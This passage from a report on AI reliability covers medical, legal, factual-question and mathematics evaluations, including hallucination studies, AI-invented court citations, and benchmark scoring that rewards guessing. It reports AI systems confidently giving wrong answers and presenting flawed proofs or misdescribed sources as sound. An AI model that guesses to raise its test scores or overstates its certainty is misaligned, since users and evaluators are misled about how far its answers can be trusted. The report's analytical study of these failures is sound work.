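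One way experts can check an AI, but novices can't, is to write down their own answer before looking at the AI's. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this on every question. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and in 48 of them the physician had already written down the right answer. The disagreement gave those physicians a warning they might not have had if they had read CORA's answer first. In the other 44, the physician was wrong too, so there was a warning only if they had chosen a different wrong answer.

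A warning is useful only if it leads to a closer look, and the physicians still abandoned 17 of those 48 right answers. When the two answers differ, the physician can open the cited passage and look for a fact that rules one of them out. Asking whether the passage supports the AI's answer isn't enough, because the physicians did that and often accepted a passage because it was on the right topic. It may help to ask whether the passage would also fit their own answer. Nobody has tested this, but it targets the kind of mistake they made.

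Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should warn users when a search found little evidence, show whether a source proves the answer or only matches the subject, and require a check before anyone changes an answer. They also want researchers to report results separately for cases where the clinician and the AI disagree, especially those where the AI is wrong. The overall accuracy figure of 82.6% does not show that physicians gave up 15 right answers for wrong ones with convincing citations.

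Checking sources doesn't catch omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. To find them, a doctor can compare their own plan with the AI's and ask why each item appears in one but not the other. Wu and colleagues' calculation suggests that doctors would gain a lot even by accepting everything the AI's plan adds. In a real clinic that would mean some unnecessary tests, whose cost NOHARM doesn't count, so it would be better to accept or reject each item for a stated reason.

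Lay users can try the same checks, but they have much less knowledge to compare the answers against. Someone with a new rash can guess at the cause before asking a chatbot, and can open the links it gives. But they are unlikely to know that the answer depends on a medicine they started last week, or to notice that the chatbot didn't ask about it and the linked page doesn't mention it.

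## Legal questions: research tools, court filings and consumer advice

A legal answer usually rests on a statute or court decision that the reader can look up, which ought to make it easier to check than a diagnosis. Finding the document confirms that it exists, but the reader still has to work out what the court decided, whether a later court overruled it, and whether it applies where they live. AI tools make mistakes on all three, and lawyers don't always catch them.

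### The Stanford study of legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 and early 2024, both launched AI tools that answer questions using documents retrieved from their databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools that spring, along with GPT-4, which had to answer from memory. They registered their 202 questions in advance, so they couldn't later pick only the ones that made the tools look bad. Of these, 80 were general questions like those in bar exams, and 70 depended on a particular place or a change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistaken assumption for the tool to correct.

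The researchers marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement, or if a source cited for a true statement didn't support it. They classed refusals and answers without sources as incomplete.

This definition is much broader than the one LexisNexis used in its promise, which covered only whether a link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by LexisNexis's standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would never hallucinate.

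| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | about 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 17% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | 21% | 44% | about 45% |

The last row, calculated from the others, is the relevant one for someone who already has an answer. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about as many questions as Lexis+ AI, but only because it gave so few complete answers. It searched Thomson Reuters' own practice guides, not cases and statutes. Westlaw's tool had more chances to make a false statement because it wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

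All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. The marking was fairly consistent. When another researcher marked 48 of the answers without seeing the original marks, the two sets of marks agreed on 85.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.77.

These rates describe software from the spring of 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. But people still quote the rates as current. In June 2026, for example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* gave 17–33% as the range for how often such systems hallucinate now. The study is more useful today for the kinds of mistake it found than for its rates.

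### A real case that doesn't support the answer

In one answer, Lexis+ AI wrote that a new Missouri law made unauthorised sleeping and camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour. It cited *Byrd v. State*, a 2023 decision of the Missouri Supreme Court.

Lexis+ AI didn't mention that the court struck the law down in the very decision it cited. Someone who has been sleeping on state land could try to check the answer and still miss this. The citation leads to a real case, and the decision describes the law much as Lexis+ AI did, because a court has to explain what a law says before ruling on it. A reader who stopped at that description would conclude that the answer was right.

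Magesh and colleagues would class this as a false statement, since they judged citations only in answers that were otherwise correct. The citation makes the error harder to catch because it appears to confirm the statement. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' experiment had the same trouble with passages that were on the right topic but didn't support the answer.

Retrieval can cause such errors because search software looks for similar wording, and a decision upholding a law may use much the same words as one striking it down. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it described a real case whose plaintiff was named William Luther. Westlaw's tool sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had decided, or presented one side's argument as the court's ruling.

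Westlaw's tool also stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the text first and then left out citations to any case flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to protect users removed the citations that could have shown them a rule was out of date.

Later research suggests these errors are still hard to catch. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) sorts false citations into five kinds and ranks them by how hard they are to verify. The kinds include impossible volume numbers, wrong page references and false descriptions of what a case says. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that misrepresentations of a real source were much harder to detect than citations to the wrong source. One likely reason is that two passages can discuss the same legal doctrine but support different conclusions.

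Lawyers can leave AI errors in a brief even after a warning. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The lawyer responsible admitted revising it with AI without checking the citations, and filed a correction the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

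### AI tools compared with lawyers

Magesh and colleagues had no human comparison, so their study can't show whether a lawyer would have done better. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, included a human comparison in its October 2025 *VLAIR* report on legal research. The company collected 200 questions and reference answers from large US law firms. According to Mondaq, one question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over non-profit organisations.

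Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three specialised tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, in July 2025. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions over two weeks, using any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the sources for 40%, and clarity and suitability for 10%.

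The AI products scored 74–78% overall and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialised tools scored 78–81%, ChatGPT 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to Xira. The specialised tools had better sources, scoring an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on that measure.

The lawyers' score may understate the quality of their advice. They tended to write short, direct answers, which could lose marks for leaving out points in the model answer. (The physicians on HealthBench had the same problem.) The lawyers still did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question. The AI products scored higher on average but failed completely, with a score of zero, more often. Some of those failures were harmless because the tool crashed or reported that it couldn't find the right documents, so a user would know to look elsewhere.

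One of the report's findings doesn't fit its overall scores. Vals AI found that AI outscored the lawyers by an average of 31 points on 75% of the questions, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they did better. Those figures would give the AI products an overall lead of about 21 points, but the reported lead is 5 to 9. Vals AI may have calculated the margins differently, perhaps by using the best AI answer to each question, so the overall scores are safer to rely on.

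The choice of tools is a larger problem. Vals AI invited the most widely used research companies, but neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results. Both had been involved in its first report in February 2025, which covered other legal tasks. LawSites (2025) lists the vendors in that report as Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the lawyers beat the AI tools at marking up contracts and researching company filings, and that LexisNexis withdrew from every task except legal research. When Vals AI moved legal research into a separate study, the vendors that had signed up for it dropped out.

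Vendors could also withdraw at any time before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. A company with a poor score has a reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably make specialised tools as a group look better than they are. OpenAI had the same right to withdraw, but ChatGPT's score is less of a worry because it was the only general chatbot in the study.

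ChatGPT has changed a lot since July 2025 and would probably score higher now. Thomson Reuters has published a newer test of its own CoCounsel tool, in which experienced attorneys reviewed the tool's work on 50 complex tasks (Alexander, 2026, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*). The company wrote the benchmark, ran the test and sells the tool. It had also refused Magesh and colleagues access to Westlaw's AI three times, and agreed only after they had published results for its other product.

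Some researchers want a public body to run such tests. In a 2026 paper described by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, they suggest the US standards agency NIST, which already tests facial recognition. If money is short, they would prioritize areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask an ordinary chatbot.

### Invented cases in court filings

Court records show what happens when people rely on AI answers without checking them. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

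Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a public database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. He had found 206 cases by July 2025, according to MPR News (2025). The count was 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Lee (2026), a barrister, keeps a separate UK tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October.

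Vaquill, a legal data company, downloaded Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The courts usually didn't establish which AI tool a lawyer had used. Where they did, the tool was ChatGPT or another GPT model in about half the entries, but in some 30 to 40 it was a product sold to lawyers. In an April 2026 case, a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

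We can't tell from these counts whether lawyers handle AI more safely than the public does, because nobody knows how many documents each group has filed that were written with AI. Suppose that people representing themselves had filed 100,000 and lawyers had filed 50,000 (all the totals in this example are invented). The 885 entries for people representing themselves would then be 0.9% of their documents, and the 587 entries for lawyers would be 1.2% of theirs, so the lawyers would have the worse rate. If lawyers had filed 500,000 instead, their rate would be 0.1%.

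The count of errors is also incomplete. A case enters the database only if someone notices the invented material, a court discusses it and Charlotin finds the decision. A busy judge may not look up every citation, and a person without a lawyer may not know how to check the other side's. In 2025 Charlotin suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found. In 2026 he told Robert that he didn't think there were that many, all things considered. Both statements may be true, since a large number of cases could still be a tiny share of all filings.

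New cases seem to be declining. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, which is plausible because software can check whether a case exists. But the counts for the latest quarters may still rise as he finds more decisions. Some errors may also have shifted from citing imaginary cases to misdescribing real ones, which courts are less likely to notice.

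KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a Stanford study of lawsuits filed in 2026 in two California counties. More than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI-assisted writing. If that is typical of other courts, 2,334 cases worldwide is a small number. The estimate depends on detection software, and AI writing is particularly difficult to detect in legal documents because so much of their language is standard. To get an error rate, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of the AI-assisted filings.

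In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) looked for bad citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025, whether or not anyone had used AI. About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before ChatGPT, and they found no spike in invalid citations.

AI may still have added errors. If 5% of filings in a year used AI and 2% of the citations in them were invented, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, which would be very hard to detect on top of 6%. Sobel and colleagues stress how difficult it is to tell AI hallucinations from human mistakes at this scale. The 6% rate does show that AI shouldn't be compared with perfect citations. But many human errors, such as a wrong page number, do little harm because a reader can usually still find the right case, which is impossible if the case was invented.

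### Everyday legal and money questions

Most people with a legal problem want to know things like whether they can return a faulty washing machine or what to do about a debt, and never file anything in court. In November 2025, the UK consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 common questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Its experts rated the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and combined the ratings into a score out of 100.

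TechRound reports that Perplexity scored highest, with 71, followed by Google's AI Overviews (70), Gemini (69), Microsoft's Copilot (68), ChatGPT (64) and Meta AI (55). People in Which?'s survey used ChatGPT most.

As with HealthBench, these scores aren't shares of right answers, and a clear, relevant answer with a serious mistake could still score well. Which? found that the tools often made mistakes and sometimes gave risky advice. The result is hard to use because the 40 questions covered so many subjects that few can have been about any one area of law. Which? also didn't score a human adviser on the same questions. In the survey, just over one in ten respondents said they always or often relied on AI for legal advice, and one in six said the same about financial advice.

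A study in Bangladesh, *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025), tested four models on 250 questions from people with actual legal problems. The questions came from a Facebook group where verified legal experts answer the public, and three licensed lawyers judged the models' answers. The models often gave good, well-organised answers, but they also invented case citations, described the wrong procedures and sometimes gave advice that could do harm. The models are old (one was GPT-4.1 Mini), and their training data may have included relatively little Bangladeshi law.

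The researchers also had an LLM grade the answers. The lawyers rated OpenAI's model significantly higher than the others, but the LLM's grades showed no difference between the models. A developer who used only those grades could have unknowingly chosen a worse model for the public.

Lay people may prefer a chatbot's legal advice even when they are capable of recognising it. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports experiments in which people read legal advice from lawyers and from an LLM. When they didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the LLM's advice. In another experiment, people could tell the two apart, unlike the readers in Shekar and colleagues' medical study, who did no better than chance.

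Simpler language doesn't explain the preference, since a standard readability measure rated the LLM's advice "very difficult" and the lawyers' "difficult". Some readers may have taken the harder language as a sign of expertise, but testing that would require advice matched for complexity. The experiments measured willingness to act on the advice, which isn't evidence that the LLM's was better. They also left out chatbots' real-life advantage in speed. The lawyers often took days or weeks to reply, while the LLM answered almost instantly.

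## Factual questions with one answer, and the option not to answer

Some questions have one short answer that an expert could look up, such as the maximum daily dose of a drug or the year a court decided a case. A tester can mark the answers against a key, which avoids most of the disagreement among doctors that affects HealthBench scores. These questions also make it easy to study whether the system should have answered at all, which most tests ignore.

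A system that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong can be dependable without being very accurate. Suppose one chatbot answers all 1,000 questions in a test and gets 800 right, while another answers only 620 and gets 600 right. The first is more accurate (80% of all questions right, against 60%), but 20% of its answers are wrong, compared with about 3% of the second chatbot's (20 out of 620). When the second chatbot declines, the user at least knows to ask a pharmacist or check a reference book.

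This works only if the chatbot tends to decline the questions it would get wrong. If the first chatbot declined 380 questions at random, about 20% of its remaining answers would still be wrong. Even when a chatbot declines the right questions, someone with nobody else to ask gains little from "I don't know". Which chatbot is better therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, but most tests give the two the same score.

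### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame this kind of scoring for many of the false statements that models make with confidence. They compare models to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer earns no points. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

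The first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge amount of text, already makes some errors likely. The model can't work out an arbitrary fact like a birthday from other facts. Kalai and colleagues' mathematics implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes.

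Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains a false statement.

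Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If they are ranked by the percentage of correct answers, a model that declines the remaining 30 questions scores 70%, and one that guesses scores about 76%. The second model ranks higher because it gains about six points from lucky guesses and loses none for its roughly 24 false answers. Developers who train models to do well in such rankings will tend to produce models that guess.

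This is a plausible argument about incentives, but Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under different scoring to see whether it made fewer false statements. How much the scoring contributes to the problem is still unknown.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues would make errors cost points, as some exams for people do (India's JEE engineering entrance exam, for example, and the American SAT in earlier years). Suppose a tester wants a model to answer only if its chance of being right is above some threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score from answering is:

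*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is better than declining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. So answering is better only when the chance of being right is above the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) The average score from answering is then:

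| Chance of being right | Ordinary scoring | Errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −1.80 |
| 60% | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.60 |

"I don't know" scores 0 in both columns, so answering scores better in every row under ordinary scoring, but only in the last row under the penalty.

A higher threshold makes sense when an error could do more harm. The penalty for an error is 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 points at 0.99. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to match the penalty to the real harm, which varies with the question and the user. They suggest that testers choose a few thresholds and state them in the instructions. A tester could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty rises.

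They also want these penalties in the tests that developers already compete on. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

The scheme has limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It gives every error on a test the same penalty, so a wrong birthday loses as many points as a wrong dose. It also doesn't account for other useful replies, such as asking about a symptom that the user left out.

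### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that does penalise errors. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. A system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy.

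One question is how much energy a ton of coal coke contains, in millions of British thermal units to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. If a model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, that counts as not answering. Models have no web access, and their instructions state that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

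The main score is 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions, so it runs from −100 to 100. Because an error subtracts one point, this is Kalai and colleagues' scheme with a confidence threshold of 0.5. However, the instructions don't include the penalty, so the model cannot determine how confident it should be before answering.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate. They take the questions a model did not get fully right and calculate the share it answered wrongly, rather than partly correctly or not at all. The table shows four models from the November 2025 launch. The last two columns and the figures marked with a tilde are derived from the published figures.

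| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Main score | Wrong, share of all questions | Right, share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | ~−10 | 49% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | ~0 | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | ~49% | 4.8 | 31% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | ~−6 | 22% | 42% |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy but scored below 0. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored higher than GPT-5 with less than half its accuracy, because it declined to answer far more often.

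The last column matters most to someone who has already received an answer. By that measure, Haiku was no better than GPT-5, and more than half of each model's clearly right or wrong answers were wrong. Haiku gave wrong answers less often overall, but only because it answered fewer questions.

The best model also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus did best on law and Grok 4 on health, so a person with a medical question could have chosen badly by picking the overall leader. Among models whose size was public, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

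### The leading models of autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis updated the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has both the best main score, 67, and the best accuracy, 79% (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). That is a big improvement on the best accuracy at launch, 39%, especially since the questions are now harder.

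The main score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers. This implies that Fable 5.2, which was right on about 79% of questions, was wrong on about 12%. It gave a partly right answer or no answer on the other 9%. Of its clearly right or wrong answers, about 87% were right (79 out of 91).

But Fable 5.2 is much less impressive at recognising what it doesn't know. It didn't answer about 21% of questions correctly, including about 12% that it answered wrongly, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting had the lowest rate, 4%, but it must have been less accurate than Fable 5.2. Its main score was no higher than 64, the third-best result, and with so few wrong answers, that means it got at most about 66% of questions right.

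Which of the two is better depends on the cost of an error. If errors cost 3 points, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43 (79 − 3 × 12). Gemini 4 Carbon would overtake it if its accuracy were above about 49%. Someone asking about drug doses might well prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, and someone doing a pub quiz would want Fable 5.2. (Either model might behave differently if the instructions stated the higher penalty.)

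The hallucination rate can be misleading because it leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it can rise as the model improves. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 40 wrong and declines 360. Its hallucination rate is 10% (40 out of 400). If its next version also correctly answers 300 of the questions it used to decline, the rate rises to 40% (40 out of 100), even though the number of wrong answers hasn't changed. Fable 5.2's rate of 57% is partly a result of this, because it is calculated on only the hardest fifth of the questions.

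A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. It probably knows few of the answers and declines most of the questions.

The 87% and 4% figures don't describe everyday use, because Artificial Analysis chose difficult questions and didn't let the models search the web, which ordinary chatbots often do. Search should reduce errors, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can still guess when the search finds nothing useful. The questions are also all in English, and many come from American and British sources.

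In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis still gives accuracy on this test twice the weight of avoiding hallucination (10% versus 5%).

### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

A system can only answer or decline, but if it also stated its confidence as a percentage, users could judge how much checking each answer needs. They can take the percentage at face value only if the system is well calibrated. The table compares two hypothetical systems that each give 300 answers.

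| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, well-calibrated system | Right, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 70 |

The overconfident system's confidence is too high by 10, 20 and 25 percentage points. Researchers often combine such gaps by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives about 19 points here. The system's confidence is still somewhat useful, because its 95% answers are right more often than its 60% ones. A user who had seen the table could read "95%" as "70%", but no such correction would help if the system lacked discrimination.

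*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models' confidence matched their accuracy on very hard questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. The final version has 2,500 questions, written by specialists around the world. Models gave a confidence level with each answer, and the combined calibration error was 73–89 percentage points for models from early 2025 and before. The best of them got only about 8% of the questions right in the first tests, so the models must typically have reported being 80% or 90% sure of answers that were nearly all wrong.

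Phan and colleagues kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, which makes the models' overconfidence look worse than it was. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. If a tester keeps only the 100 it got wrong, the model will seem overconfident by 90 percentage points. The exam therefore shows that models could be very sure of wrong answers, but not how often this happens with ordinary questions.

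A later version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), still gives errors above 70 points for most of the models tested, but it was published in January, so it doesn't cover current models. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, calibration had improved by mid-2026, but discrimination had not improved consistently.

The AA-Omniscience results are the closest evidence for the leading models of autumn 2026. They show that Gemini 4 Carbon seldom gives wrong answers to questions it can't answer correctly, at least when its instructions encourage it to decline. They don't show whether its answers are right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. Users shouldn't assume that they are, or that another model would be as likely to decline when it can't answer correctly.

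### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores assume that the answer key is right. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that is always right will score about 90%, because its correct answers to those questions count as errors. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because it has seen the key or made the same mistake as the key's author.

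Penalties for errors magnify the problem. With the same faulty key, a model that is always right would score 80 on AA-Omniscience's scale (90 − 10) and only 60 if each error subtracted 3 points (90 − 3 × 10). Faulty keys also matter more as models improve. If 3% of the AA-Omniscience key were wrong, that could account for a quarter of Fable 5.2's answers that were marked wrong.

Tests made of questions that models fail are especially likely to have errors in their answer keys. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and the key is wrong for 50 of them. Models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, so the tester discards those and keeps the remaining 190. The models' answers almost never match the 50 wrong answers in the key, so the tester keeps all 50 of those questions. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21% (50 out of 240).

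Something like this may have happened with Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific papers, used both people and AI to compare the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published research. It estimated that about 29% were wrong or misleading, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to fully check the answers. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. The exam's organisers then did their own check and found an error rate of 18%.

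*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole exam. Specialists reviewed each question and answer, and several AI models tried each question eight times to show where their answers differed from the answer key. When a question was faulty but fixable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and other experts decided on the final version.

| Result | Questions | Share |
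|---|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

This doesn't mean that 73% of the answers were wrong, because some repairs added a missing condition to the question or fixed its notation. Zhai and colleagues also recorded faults in the worked solutions, which don't affect a model's score. They classed questions as uncertain when experts disagreed or nobody on the project had the right expertise.

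Eight leading models scored 7–10 points higher on the corrected exam. On questions where the original question or answer had been wrong, they gained 30–40 points. If nothing else affected their scores, between a sixth and a third of the questions would have had such a fault. That is consistent with the two earlier estimates, although those covered fewer subjects.

Some of the gain could come from the review method, because the reviewers saw the models' answers and may have been more likely to correct the answer key when several models agreed on a different answer. Models often make the same mistakes, so a few of the corrections could be wrong. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but they left the final decisions to human experts and published the corrected questions for others to check.

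They also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with faults in the question or answer. A confident answer that doesn't match the key is therefore a good reason to check the key. A faulty key can also make a model look overconfident when it is right, as happened in Rabanser and colleagues' study.

### What the exam scores tell a lay user

The leading models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. If 18% of the whole answer key were wrong, a model that was always right would score about 82%, so Fable 5.2 may be closer to perfect accuracy than its score implies.

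The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. That score isn't directly comparable with Fable 5.2's score on the original exam, which was six points higher, because the questions are different and Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond without tools.

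Both scores are good evidence that current models can answer many questions that only a few specialists could. A lay user can reasonably conclude that a leading model knows far more than they do about almost any academic subject. The scores don't show that the model will get a quarter or a third of that user's own questions wrong, because most people's questions are much easier than these.

Users also can't tell from the scores which answers to trust. Humanity's Last Exam gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model that declines the questions it would get wrong scores the same as one that confidently makes up answers to them.

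Testers could make the scores more useful by letting models decline to answer and reporting how many of the remaining answers were wrong. The scores would still depend on the answer key, except in fields where a program can check an answer directly, as it can with some mathematical proofs.

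## Mathematical proofs: expert review and checking by computer

A new mathematical proof has no answer key, so either an expert reads it and judges whether each step follows from the ones before, or someone writes it in a form that a computer can check. A proof that passes a computer check can be dependable even if the AI system that wrote it usually fails.

### First Proof

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on questions from their own research. The mathematicians have solved the questions but haven't published the solutions, so the systems can't have seen them. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed the first ten questions in February, and anyone could attempt them. There was no formal grading, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some of the attempted solutions were nearly impossible to check.

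The second batch was a stricter test. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new questions. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and university teams had built the other three on commercial models. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it.

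A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust another mathematician to fix it without a second review.

| | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
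| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

In total, 17 of the 39 solutions passed. (ProofCouncil lost one question to a technical fault, and Momus's makers reported faults that corrupted its run.)

Some of the rejected solutions were openly partial, which does little harm, but others were presented as complete. On a question about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real result but stated that it holds everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. This hid the main difficulty of the problem, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding the mistake. On another question, the same model cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The theorem was practically the statement the model had to prove, and the paper doesn't contain it.

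The referees often found that a solution explained the routine steps in great detail but barely explained the hardest one, sometimes with just a remark that it followed from "standard arguments". The amount of detail was therefore a poor guide to whether a proof was correct.

Mathematicians make mistakes too. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports the results of a search for counterexamples in 656 papers posted online before August 2026 (*AI reviews are the new normal*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). About 6% had a central claim that needed reworking, and another 30% had an error with a simple repair. These rates aren't directly comparable with the rejection rates above, because mathematicians decide when a paper is ready to post, while the AI systems had to produce something within a day.

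### The cost of checking by hand

Thirty referees spent two days grading the 39 solutions, which is about a day and a half of expert time for each. In October, 30 reviewers spent two days on a third batch, according to First Proof (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote its ten solutions for $36 in total. If an expert's day cost $500 (an invented figure), checking a solution would cost about $670, compared with less than $4 for writing it.

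The October results were better. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists nine correct solutions for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, four for MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege, and none for Humanize, which used an open model.

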